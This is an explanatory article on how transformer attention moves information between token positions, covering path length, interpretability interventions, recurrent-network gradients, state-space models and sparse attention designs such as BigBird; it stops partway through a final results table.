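# How Information Moves Between Token Positions in Transformer Attention

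## How attention moves information between positions

A transformer is a kind of neural network that processes a sequence, usually text. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, using an encoder that processed the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation one piece at a time. Most leading models now use only the decoder, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models.

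Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a *position* in the sequence, and the model keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position from the first layer to the last. To continue "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it", the model computes the next word from the vector at the final position, which at first represents only "it". For "trophy" to affect the prediction, attention must carry information about that word eight positions forward, because no other operation in the network can move information between positions.

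### The vector at each position

The vector at a position begins as the token's *embedding*, which the model looks up in a learned table. Every layer then adds its output to this vector. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself. An earlier layer's output stays in the sum unless another layer cancels it, and later layers have access to that output only through the sum.

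Each layer contains an attention block followed by a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). If $x_i$ is the stream at position $i$ on entering a layer, then

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

The attention term depends on the vectors at other positions, while the MLP term depends on position $i$ alone. Vaswani and colleagues apply the MLP "to each position separately and identically". Normalization steps, which the equations leave out, also rescale each position's vector separately.

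Elhage and colleagues consider a model without attention, which turns a token into its embedding and the embedding directly into a prediction. At best, this model can learn which token tends to follow which, so that "Barack" makes "Obama" likely. Adding MLPs would let it compute more complex things about "Barack", but it would still have no information about the rest of the sentence, because only attention moves information between positions.

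### One attention head

An attention block consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Within a head, three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. The match between the query at one position and the key at another sets how strongly the first reads the second. The value is what gets moved. For a head whose queries and keys have $d$ entries,

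$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O.$$

The fraction on the left is the *softmax* function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each share $A_{ij}$ is an *attention weight*. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradient is almost zero. The output matrix $W_O$ then converts the weighted mixture of values back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

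Both sums stop at position $i$ because of the *causal mask*, which lets each position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. In practice, the model sets every score for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight exactly zero. During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position at once, and without the mask it could copy the answer from one position to the right.

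The attention formula has no term for word order. The 2017 model therefore added a vector for each position to the embeddings, while current models typically apply a position-dependent rotation to the queries and keys. Both methods let a head attend to tokens by position as well as by content. In a small experiment in *InfoFlow* (2026), one special token came to attend to positions 1, 2 and 3 with a weight of one third each and to all other positions with a weight of zero, regardless of which tokens were there.

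The 2017 base model had eight heads per attention block, each working with 64 numbers per position, while the full vectors had 512. As originally described, the block joins the eight results end to end and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the outputs, so one can speak of a single head's contribution.

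### Paths, hops and path length

Across stacked layers, these reads form a network of routes called the *attention graph*. It has one node per position at the input and one per position after each layer, with an edge wherever one position reads another. Each position also has an edge to itself in the next layer, because the residual stream carries its vector forward.

In *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, Li and Guo (2026) represent one layer of this graph as a table of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the mask allows a read or a position continues to itself. Multiplying the table by itself once per layer, while recording only whether a route exists, gives every pair of positions between which information can travel. MLPs and normalization add no edges. With the ordinary causal mask, a single layer links every earlier position to every later one, so further layers add no new pairs. Masks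 that allow fewer reads need more layers to make all their possible connections.

A *path* is a chain of edges from an input token to a later node. A *hop* is a move along the path from one position to a different one, and the *path length* is the number of hops. Passing through a layer at the same position does not count as a hop.

Consider "The old clock stopped" in a model with two layers, with one token per word. Information about "old" can reach the position of "stopped" in three ways:

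- "stopped" reads "old" in layer 1 and keeps what it received (one hop);
- "old" stays where it is through layer 1, and "stopped" reads it in layer 2 (one hop);
- "clock" reads "old" in layer 1, and "stopped" reads "clock" in layer 2 (two hops).

On the two-hop path, the position of "clock" no longer holds only "clock" when "stopped" reads it. It holds something closer to "old clock".

Information from "old" at position 2 can reach "stopped" at position 4 in as few as one hop, because the mask lets position 4 read position 2 directly. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) used a similar measure to compare types of layer. Three paths connect the two words, and the number of paths grows quickly with distance and the number of layers. In a 12-layer model, 352,716 paths connect two positions ten places apart, even if all the heads in a layer count as a single edge.

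The weight of a path depends on the text and the trained model. Suppose "clock" attends to "old" with weight 0.8 in layer 1, and "stopped" attends to "clock" with weight 0.5 in layer 2. The path from "old" through "clock" to "stopped" then has weight 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If "stopped" also attends directly to "old" with weight 0.1 in each layer, the path through "clock" has four times the weight of either direct path.

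This doesn't show whether the model's answer depends on the path. The model may not use the information about "old" once it arrives, or the information may arrive by two routes, either of which would be enough to produce the answer.

Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, connect weight to influence with a bound. They ask how much the vector at a destination changes when the vector at a source changes slightly, and show that this sensitivity is at most a constant times an entry of a product of attention matrices. For two layers with attention matrices $A_1$ and $A_2$, the product is

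$$(I+A_2)(I+A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream passing straight through. In the row for "stopped" and the column for "old", $A_1$ and $A_2$ give the two direct reads, and $A_2A_1$ gives the route through "clock". Each entry is an upper bound, so a small entry limits the possible influence, but a large entry does not establish that there is any.

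The same work explains why the existence of a path is little evidence that the information it carries is useful. Softmax gives every permitted read a weight above zero, so some information about "old" reaches every later position, whether or not it is useful there. Lee and Clark add that "stopped" can put more or less weight on "clock" but cannot separate out the part that came from "old". This is true of the attention weights, but a head's value matrix can pass some components of a vector and drop others, so a trained model may have more control over the mixture than the attention weights alone would give it.

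Attention weight also differs from the amount of information moved. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant, and Elhage and colleagues observed that heads then put their weight on default tokens whose value vectors are small. They therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector. *Harmonic Circuit* (2026), a study of models that generate music, scores an edge by how much the receiving vector shrinks when the source's contribution is removed.

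Some published path lengths count attention heads rather than hops. Elhage and colleagues define a path's order as the number of attention heads it passes through, and other studies call this number the path's length. It can differ from the number of hops. For example, if "stopped" attends to "old" in layer 1 and then to itself in layer 2, the path passes through two heads but makes only one hop.

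### Where a head reads and what it moves

The four matrices of a head always act in pairs. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top$, and the vector the head moves from position $j$ to position $i$ is $x_jW_VW_O$. The query and key matrices therefore appear only as the product $W_QW_K^\top$, and the value and output matrices only as $W_VW_O$. Elhage and colleagues call the query-key product the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head reads from, and the value-output product the *OV circuit*, which determines what it moves.

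This split causes visible errors in a model with a single attention layer. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "keep" and raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", while the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Because neither circuit combines all three words, the head also raises the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

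In a model with more than one layer, a head can use what earlier heads wrote, which researchers call *composition*. When an earlier head's output enters a later head's values, the two heads move information in two steps. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the later one can receive information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and they suggest that composition may make heads of the second kind unnecessary.

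The earlier output can instead enter the later head's queries or keys, which changes where that head reads. Consider the text "The old clock stopped but the new clock ran. The old one". An early head might copy "old" into the vectors at the first "clock" and at "one", and "new" into the vector at the second "clock". A later head at "one" could then match "old" in its query with "old" in the key at the first "clock", and so read from that position rather than the second "clock". The later head might move only "clock" to "one", but "old" still affects the result because its presence in the query and key determined where the head read.

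Many maps of information flow leave out that second kind of influence. The simplest way to trace content is to record the attention weights and hold them fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens and can be decomposed exactly, but this method doesn't explain the weights themselves. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator this way, acknowledges that its graph explains where information flows but not why the model attends where it does, and adds that earlier tracing work on language models had the same restriction. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) aim to fill that gap by breaking attention patterns down into interactions between features of the two positions.

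### Observation and intervention

A plot of attention weights records what the model did on one text. It might show a verb attending to its object, or "her" attending to "lawyer". Such plots are easy to make and often look like explanations, but they are observations and don't show what the model would have done under other conditions.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review evidence that a token's attention weight may not reflect its effect on the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) found attention patterns that differed dramatically from the learned ones but produced the same predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing high-attention tokens often changed little, while removing some low-attention tokens did severe damage.

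In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. *Activation patching* copies an internal vector from one run into another. For example, one could run the model on "The new clock stopped", save the vector at "clock" after layer 1, and insert it into the run on "The old clock stopped". If the prediction moves toward the model's prediction for the "new" sentence, the vector at "clock" carried information about the adjective and later parts of the model used it. Path patching is a variant that confines the change to chosen routes.

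*Ablation* removes a component's output by replacing it with zero or its average value. The average is less disruptive, since zero may be a value that the rest of the network never received in training. *Attention knockout* blocks chosen positions from attending to chosen others, as the causal mask does. Preventing "stopped" from attending to "old" in both layers would cut the two one-hop paths but leave the path through "clock" open, so an unchanged prediction would not show that "old" is irrelevant.

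Redundancy causes the same difficulty for ablation. If two heads do the same job, testing them one at a time makes each look dispensable, even though removing both changes a great deal. Michel and colleagues tested all 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed very little. Kadem and Zheng interpret this result as a sign of such overlap.

Patching can also produce the opposite error. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites a case in which altering part of a vector flipped a model's behavior through a direction that the unaltered model does not use. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that even when patching does recover a behavior, the rest of the network is still contributing, so the result does not show that the patched heads would suffice alone. *From Approximation to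 Emergence* (2026) calls for several results together before claiming a mechanism. Patching should restore the behavior, ablation should destroy it, and a simpler replacement for the proposed circuit should preserve it, all on examples that were not used in the search.

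## The 2017 claim that attention joins any two positions in one step

When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, the leading translation systems were recurrent or convolutional. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time, updating a running summary, its *state*, at each token. If a verb at the end of a long sentence depends on a subject at the beginning, information about the subject has to be preserved through every update in between. In a self-attention layer, information can pass directly between positions in a sequence, including from the subject to the verb. Vaswani and colleagues gave this as one of three reasons for preferring attention, along with the amount of computation per layer and how much of it can run in parallel.

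### Path length and cost

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) compared types of layer by *maximum path length*, which *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) defines as the greatest distance a signal must travel through the network from any input position to any output position. For a text of $n$ tokens, a recurrent layer has a maximum path length of $O(n)$, so it grows in proportion to the text's length. For self-attention it is $O(1)$, the same for any length.

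Convolutional layers fall in between. Each one combines $k$ neighboring positions, so with $k = 3$ and no access to later tokens, a layer reaches two positions back. Connecting token 1,000 to token 1 would take 500 such layers. A *dilated* convolution spaces out the positions it combines, and the spacing grows from layer to layer. If the spacing triples each time, seven layers are enough, since six reach 728 positions back and seven reach 2,186. This is the $O(\log_k n)$ in the 2017 comparison.

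The table gives the formulas' values for 1,000 tokens and vectors of $d = 512$ numbers, the width of the 2017 base model. Its last row covers attention restricted to a window of $r$ neighboring positions, which Vaswani and colleagues mentioned as an option for very long texts.

| Layer | Maximum path length | For n = 1,000 | Cost per layer | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | $O(n)$ | 999 | $O(n d^2)$ | 262 million |
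| Dilated convolution, k = 3 | $O(\log_k n)$ | 7 | $O(k n d^2)$ | 786 million |
| Self-attention | $O(1)$ | 1 | $O(n^2 d)$ | 512 million |
| Windowed self-attention, r = 100 | $O(n/r)$ | about 10 | $O(r n d)$ | 51 million |

These estimates of computation are rough because the formulas drop constant factors. The self-attention formula also leaves out computing the queries, keys and values. By these formulas, attention takes less computation than recurrence only when the text has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries. The single sentences that translation systems handled in 2017 were usually that short. At 1,000 tokens, attention takes about twice as much computation as recurrence, and at 10,000 tokens, about twenty times as much.

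Besides shortening the path between positions, attention lets a layer process all 1,000 positions at once during training, while a recurrent layer must make its 1,000 updates in order. The larger 2017 model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the best earlier systems. BLEU measures word overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The model differed from earlier systems in many other ways, so we can't tell from its score how much the short paths contributed.

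### Why long paths made learning hard

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn, citing a 2001 review of recurrent networks by Hochreiter, Bengio and others. They did not test this claim separately.

A network learns from *gradients*, which measure how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly. To learn that token 1 matters at token 1,000, a recurrent network needs a usable gradient across all the updates between them. Take a simple network whose state is

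$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the current input and $W$ and $U$ are learned matrices. The effect of an earlier state $h_k$ on a later one is a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k} = (D_t W)(D_{t-1} W)\cdots(D_{k+1} W).$$

Each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the tanh function at step $i$. If no slope exceeds $\gamma$, and $\|W\|$ is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector, then

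$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_k}\right\| \le (\gamma\,\|W\|)^{t-k}.$$

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) derive this effect in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*. If each step multiplies the effect by at most $\gamma\|W\| = 0.9$, the fraction remaining is at most 35% after 10 steps, 0.003% after 100, and about $2 \times 10^{-46}$ after 999. This shrinking is called the *vanishing gradient*. If the factors are larger than 1, the product can explode instead. For example, $1.1^{100}$ is nearly 14,000.

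When gradients vanish, the network still learns short-range patterns but misses long-range ones, because the gradient for a weight sums contributions from every earlier step and the recent contributions are much larger than the distant ones.

Better weights would not be enough to remove the problem. In *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) argued that a network can reliably hold one bit of information while irrelevant input keeps arriving only if small disturbances to its state die out. But then the later state hardly responds to small changes in the earlier one, and the derivative that training relies on measures exactly this response. They concluded that such a network could resist noise or learn efficiently by gradient descent, but not both. In their experiment, a single recurrent neuron had to remember which of two classes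 a sequence belonged to, using only the first few inputs. Training rarely succeeded on long sequences.

Researchers proposed two solutions. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, El Hihi and Bengio blamed "too many products" and added units that update less often, so information could take some routes with fewer steps. This is the path-length argument, made more than twenty years before the transformer. They tested networks with one to six time scales on sequences of 10 to 100 steps, and adding time scales reduced errors in remembering a pattern from the start of the sequence.

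*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) kept the long path but changed the factors along it. Its analysis used the sigmoid function, whose slope is at most 0.25, so any weight below 4 gives a factor below 1. Larger weights don't generally help, because they push the function into its flat region, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. The paper's network, the LSTM, therefore has memory cells that carry their value forward with a weight of exactly 1 and no squashing function, so the product of the factors stays at 1 even over a thousand steps. Learned gates control when a cell takes in new information and when the rest of the network can read the cell. On artificial tasks, the LSTM learned dependencies more than 1,000 steps long.

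This weakens the 2017 argument considerably, because a long path does harm when the factors along it make the gradient shrink or grow, and LSTMs were already standard in translation by 2017. LSTMs did not remove every difficulty, though. *Recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that long memory causes trouble even when gradients neither vanish nor explode, because the network applies the same weights at every step. For example, with a constant input of 1, a state that follows $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_t$ settles at $1/(1-\lambda)$. Raising $\lambda$ by 0.005 moves that value from 2 to about 2.02 if $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, but from 100 to 200 if it starts at 0.99. A longer memory therefore makes the result more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes it harder for gradient descent to take a step of the right size.

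In a transformer, the repeated product runs over layers, so a six-layer model has six layers of factors whether two tokens are adjacent or 1,000 positions apart. However, the factors include the attention weights, as in Lee and Clark's bound. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 positions multiplies each value by 0.001, so even a direct read can carry a very weak signal.

### What averaging costs

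Vaswani and colleagues acknowledged that the short path has a drawback, because averaging the values leads to what they called "reduced effective resolution". If a head at "chased" in "The dog chased the cat" puts half its weight on "dog" and half on "cat", it outputs the average of their value vectors, which would be the same if the two vectors were swapped. A convolution has separate weights for each place in its window, so it can treat the word before and the word after differently.

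"Attention Is All You Need" addresses this by using several heads, so that one can read "dog" while another reads "cat" and the results can stay distinct. The paper compares different numbers of heads while keeping total computation roughly constant. On a development set, one head scored 24.9 BLEU, four scored 25.5, eight and sixteen each scored 25.8, and 32 scored 25.4. With 32 heads, each head works with only 16 numbers per position, and a separate test found that shrinking the queries and keys lowered quality.

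Several attention heads are better than one for translation overall. The BLEU scores don't show whether the benefit comes from linking distant words, since BLEU depends mostly on matching short runs of words.

### Testing the claim on distant words

In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) tested whether shorter paths help with long-range dependencies, a claim they noted had been theoretical until then. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer models to translate English into German, using the same software and about 5.9 million sentence pairs. These models all had eight layers, and the recurrent one used LSTMs. They also trained a stronger recurrent design from a different toolkit.

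The test of long-range dependencies was subject–verb agreement. Each model received an English sentence with two German translations, one correct and one in which the verb had the wrong number, such as the plural "werden" where the subject "Plan" takes the singular "wird". A model passed if it gave the correct translation the higher probability. The set contained 35,105 pairs, and the main accuracy figure covers those with more than ten words between subject and verb.

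The second task was word-sense disambiguation, in which a model has to choose the right translation of an ambiguous word, such as the German "Schlange", which can mean a snake or a line of people. Tang and colleagues suspected that transformers translate well because they are good at extracting a word's meaning from context, and that path length matters less.

After publication, they retrained the models with more closely matched designs, giving the recurrent and convolutional models transformer features such as multi-head attention and feed-forward layers. The table shows accuracy in percent for both rounds.

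| Task | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement over more than 10 words | 95.1 | 84.9 | 97.1 |
| Agreement, matched designs | 96.9 | 85.0 | 96.6 |
| Word sense, German to English | 84.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 |
| Word sense, German to English, matched designs | 88.1 | 87.2 | 89.1 |
| Word sense, German to French | 72.2 | 72.7 | 76.7 |
| Word sense, German to French, matched designs | 75.9 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

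The transformer's small lead on agreement disappeared once the designs matched. Even in the first round, the stronger recurrent model equaled or beat the transformer at distances of 13 words or more, where a short path should have helped most. The convolutional model did far worse than the recurrent one despite having shorter paths. Its 16-token reach partly explains this, but it was also less accurate than the recurrent model at distances within that reach. Widening its kernel from 3 to 7 raised accuracy to 91.3%, still below the recurrent model.

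Tang and colleagues attributed the transformer's lead on word sense to feature extraction, but their later results make that explanation less convincing. With matched designs, the lead over the recurrent model fell from 6.3 points to 1.0 in English and from 4.5 to 0.9 in French, so much of the original advantage came from parts of the design that a recurrent network can also have. The test also can't rule out some help from short paths, because choosing a word's sense requires information from other words and the test did not vary how far away those words were.

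The agreement test also has a weakness, because all the models, including the recurrent ones, had attention from the German decoder to the English source. A recurrent decoder whose state no longer held the German subject could still retrieve the English subject in one step. The test therefore compares whole translation systems and provides weaker evidence about what happens when every path is long.

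Tang and colleagues found that the number of heads matters at long distances. They trained smaller models on about 135,000 sentence pairs, copying the settings of an earlier study in which transformers had done worse than LSTMs. Accuracy on distant agreement rose from 71.9% with two heads to 73.8% with four and 75.3% with eight, while the recurrent model reached 77.7%. Their explanation is that nearby words can crowd out distant ones when there are few heads. This fits the concern about averaging, since accuracy differed even though all three transformers had a direct path between distant positions.

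### Recall in newer recurrent models

Interest in recurrence returned with *state-space models*, of which Mamba is the best known. They also carry a state from token to token, but computers can process their updates efficiently during training. The main difference from attention is now memory. As *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains, a transformer stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text, while a recurrent state stays the same size. *Benchmarking the Computational and Representational Efficiency of State Space Models against Transformers* (2026) cites tests in which state-space models handled 220,000 tokens within 24 gigabytes, about three times as many as transformers could.

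The same work summarizes the drawbacks of the smaller memory. At 8 billion parameters, pure Mamba models matched or beat transformers on standard language modeling but fell well behind on associative recall, where a model must find an item in the text from a cue that appeared with it. To learn to copy a string from their input, 160-million-parameter transformers needed a hundredth of the training data that Mamba did. Pretrained transformers were also much better at copying and retrieval than state-space models that predicted ordinary text about as well as they did.

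These results support the 2017 preference for attention on tasks that require exact recall. Copying a long string requires access to every token, but Tang and colleagues' agreement test required little memory because verb agreement depends only on the subject's number and person, which a small state can hold.

They don't show that path length is the reason, because attention has both the shorter path and the larger memory. A small experiment in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) helps to separate the two. It kept the sequence length at 32 and measured how many items each model could recall with at least 99% accuracy. The transformer recalled ten, the most tested, and gated linear attention, which has a fixed-size state, recalled nine. An ungated linear transformer recalled three and Mamba one.

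Distance is unlikely to explain these failures, since the sequence had only 32 tokens. The last three models all pass information through a state step by step, yet their scores range from one to nine. Memory size alone doesn't explain the differences either, since Mamba scored the same with two different state sizes and every model stayed below the theoretical limit for its memory. How a model writes to its state and reads from it evidently matters too. The experiment is too small to show how large models would rank.

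Hybrid models mix attention and Mamba layers. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison, making only 7–8% of the layers attention layers closed Mamba's gap on recall, so a model can recall well without attention in most of its layers. The result doesn't show whether the gap closed because of the one-step path between any two positions or because of the stored key and value for every token, since even one full attention layer restores both.

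*Retrievit* (2026) compared transformers, state-space models and hybrids of the two on artificial retrieval tasks. Hybrids beat pure state-space models. When the task was to retrieve dense information from the text, hybrids could learn from less data than transformers and handle inputs beyond those seen in training better. Transformers still did better on two-hop association, in which a model has to link one item to a second and the second to a third.

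## Sparse attention, where distant tokens need several steps

Full attention moves information between positions in one step, but its computation grows with the square of the text's length. For 100,000 tokens, each head in a causal model computes about 5 billion scores per layer. Many models therefore use *sparse attention*, in which each position reads only some of the others. If each position reads only the previous 4,096, the number of scores falls to about 400 million, but information from further back has to arrive through other positions.

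In graph theory, the maximum path length is called the *diameter*. Full attention has a diameter of 1, while sparse patterns have a larger diameter but require fewer reads. *Longer Attention Span* (Tomczak and Kuppannagari, 2025) examines one pattern that computes only 0.27% of all pairs at one million tokens.

### Windows and gaps

In *sliding-window attention*, each position attends to itself and the $w$ positions before it. Each layer therefore allows one hop of at most $w$ positions. Information from a token $d$ positions back can arrive in $\lceil d/w \rceil$ hops ($d/w$ rounded up), but no fewer. With $w = 4{,}096$, crossing 100,000 tokens takes 25 hops, so the model needs at least 25 layers.

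Conversely, $l$ layers reach $lw$ positions back. This is the model's *receptive field*, a term from convolutional networks for the part of the input that can affect an output. Looped transformers run the same layers several times, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *LT2* that $T$ passes through one window layer reach as far back as $T$ separate layers.

Jin and Sui (2026) note in *Stochastic Attention* that Mistral uses window attention in every layer, while Gemma 2 and gpt-oss alternate window layers with full-attention layers. An alternating model can still move information between any two positions in one step, but over long distances only the full-attention layers, half of the total, can do this.

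A *dilated* window leaves gaps between the positions it reads. If each position reads every fourth one over the previous 16,384, it still reads about 4,096 positions, but information can travel 100,000 tokens in 7 hops instead of 25. If every layer uses this spacing, though, every hop covers a multiple of four positions, so no path reaches a token 99,999 positions back.

Changing the spacing from layer to layer closes the gaps. Suppose information can either stay where it is or hop 1 position in the first layer, 2 in the next, 4 in the next, and so on. Every distance is a sum of different powers of two, so 17 layers can cover any distance up to 131,071. A distance of 100,000 takes six hops, because it equals 65,536 + 32,768 + 1,024 + 512 + 128 + 32.

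*Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention* (2026) varies the spacing by layer in this way and keeps a local window of fixed size. Its fixed schedules did better than learned spacing, and they still worked on texts longer than those in training, where full attention failed. The paper attributes the success on longer texts to the fixed offsets, which limit attention to relative distances that occurred in training, so that result is not evidence about path length.

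### Random links and global tokens

Random links shorten paths without any need to plan their spacing. If every position reads $r$ others at random, one hop reaches $r$ positions, two hops reach about $r^2$, and $h$ hops reach about $r^h$, until many of the links lead to positions already reached. Reaching all $n$ positions therefore takes about $\log n / \log r$ hops.

A *global token* attends to every position, and every position attends to it. Information can move from any token to the global token in one layer and to any other token in the next, so two layers are enough at any sequence length. However, all the information sent this way has to pass through one fixed-size vector.

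| Pattern | Hops over distance $d$ | For $d$ = 100,000 | Same under a causal mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Window, $w$ = 4,096 | $\lceil d/w \rceil$ | 25 | Yes |
| Power-of-two spacings | Number of ones in $d$ in binary | 6 | Yes |
| 21 random links each | About $\log n/\log r$ | About 4 | Not for nearby tokens |
| Global token at the start | 2 | 2 | No |

The last two rows assume that information can move in both directions, as it can in an encoder such as BERT. Under a causal mask, a path can only stay at the same position or move to a later one. A global token at position 1 can read only itself, so later positions can read it in one hop but get no information about the rest of the text from it. A global token at position $g$ can relay information only from positions at or before $g$ to positions at or after $g$. A causal model would therefore need relay tokens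 at intervals throughout the text.

Many windowed language models keep the first few tokens visible. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) explains that models learn to put unneeded attention on these tokens, and that performance collapses once the window moves past them. One remedy keeps the first four tokens in view along with the $w-4$ most recent ones. This can't work by relaying information, since the first four tokens hold none about the later text.

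A causal model with random links also needs a local window. Under the causal mask, a path between two tokens can pass only through the positions between them. Adjacent tokens have no positions between them, so they need a direct link, which will usually be missing in a long text with few random links.

### BigBird

BigBird, a Google model, combined all three kinds of link. In *Big Bird*, Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) treated full attention as a complete graph and looked for a sparse graph that could replace it. In a random graph whose number of edges grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the shortest path between two nodes grows only with $\log n$. A random walk on such a graph also spreads quickly, which they took as an informal sign that information can flow fast between any two tokens.

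Much of the information about a word comes from its neighbors, but purely random graphs have little local structure. Zaheer and colleagues therefore drew on the *small-world* graphs of Watts and Strogatz, which combine dense local links with short paths. Watts and Strogatz start with a ring in which each node links to its nearest neighbors, then replace some of those links with random ones. BigBird keeps the local links and adds random ones, because deleting individual links would be inefficient on modern hardware.

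Zaheer and colleagues first compared the parts on texts of 512 tokens. On SQuAD, a question-answering test, a window alone scored 76.4, random links alone 83.0, and the two together 85.1. BERT, which uses full attention, scored 88.5. Random links also beat the window on the other two tasks, which fits the argument for short paths. Because the combination scored lower than BERT, the final design added global tokens.

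The main theorem covers any encoder whose attention graph contains a *star*, meaning one global token with links to and from all the others. Such an encoder can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, on bounded inputs of a fixed length, as closely as desired. This result doesn't require the window or the random links. Zaheer and colleagues also proved that a sparse encoder and decoder together can simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited numerical precision. Both results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

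They also proved a limit on sparse attention, using the task of finding, for each of $n$ vectors, the vector furthest from it. One layer of full attention can do this because it compares every pair. A sparse model with roughly $n$ links needs close to $n$ layers, assuming a standard conjecture about how hard it is to search for orthogonal vectors. Two-hop paths can quickly bring information about any vector to any position, but they don't remove this limit because each layer still makes only about $n$ comparisons.

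In later tests, BigBird processed 4,096 tokens at a time. On HotpotQA, where answers depend on facts from several documents, it scored 67.8 on the joint measure. Longformer, which uses windows and global tokens, scored 64.4, and RoBERTa, which uses full attention on a shorter input, scored 63.5. Some of BigBird's gain over RoBERTa presumably comes from its longer input. For summarization, only the encoder used sparse attention. The decoder kept full attention because summaries are short, with a median of about 200 tokens against more than 3,000 for the documents. The problem of global tokens under a causal mask therefore did not arise in these tests.

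### Stochastic Attention

Jin and Sui create random links by shuffling the token positions at each layer, applying an ordinary window to the shuffled sequence, and then restoring the original order. Two tokens that land near each other in the shuffle can exchange information even if they are far apart in the original text. Any pair shares a window with probability $(w-1)/(n-1)$, and each layer uses a new shuffle, which gives each position new neighbors.

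If the number of positions reached grows by a factor of $w$ per layer, covering $n$ positions takes about $\log_w n$ layers. Jin and Sui compare this with the fruit fly's brain, where about 130,000 neurons have about 21 links each. Since $\log_{21} 130{,}000$ is about 3.9, four layers should connect them all, and the average path in the brain is about 4.4 hops.

The match is weaker than it appears, because the prediction is for reaching every neuron, while the measured figure is an average over pairs. The proof in *Stochastic Attention* also guarantees growth by only a factor of $w/4$ per layer, which would give eight layers instead of four. The fly's brain is also highly structured, as Jin and Sui acknowledge, with far more local clustering than a random network.

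For language models, they apply the causal mask after the shuffle and argue that the growth stays logarithmic even though about half the links are lost. This can't be true for every pair, because adjacent tokens need a direct link. With 130,000 tokens and a window of 256, the chance of having that link is about 0.2% per layer. Their best model avoids the problem by running an ordinary window alongside the shuffled one and learning how much of each to use.

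Jin and Sui trained four models on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each model had about 360 million parameters, 24 layers and windows of 256 tokens. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on the remaining tests.

| Attention | WikiText perplexity | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.34 | 34.9 |
| Window | 57.05 | 35.1 |
| Shuffled window | 75.83 | 34.3 |
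| Both windows | 51.98 | 35.9 |

The shuffled window alone predicted text poorly, as expected if nearby words often have no path between them. The combined model came close to full attention on perplexity. The plain window could already reach all 2,048 tokens within nine of its 24 layers, so the combined model's improvement over it can't come from reaching more tokens. Shorter paths may explain the improvement, but the combined model also has 25 million more parameters and does twice as much attention computation. The accuracy scores are weak evidence about long-range access, since full attention scored slightly below the plain window.

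They also tried the method on Qwen3-8B without retraining the model, using sparse attention only while it processed the prompt. With full attention, the model averaged 71.5% over seven tests. The last column shows Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), which selects blocks of text by their content.

| Effective window | Window | Shuffled window | MoBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 38.1 | 49.8 | not tested |
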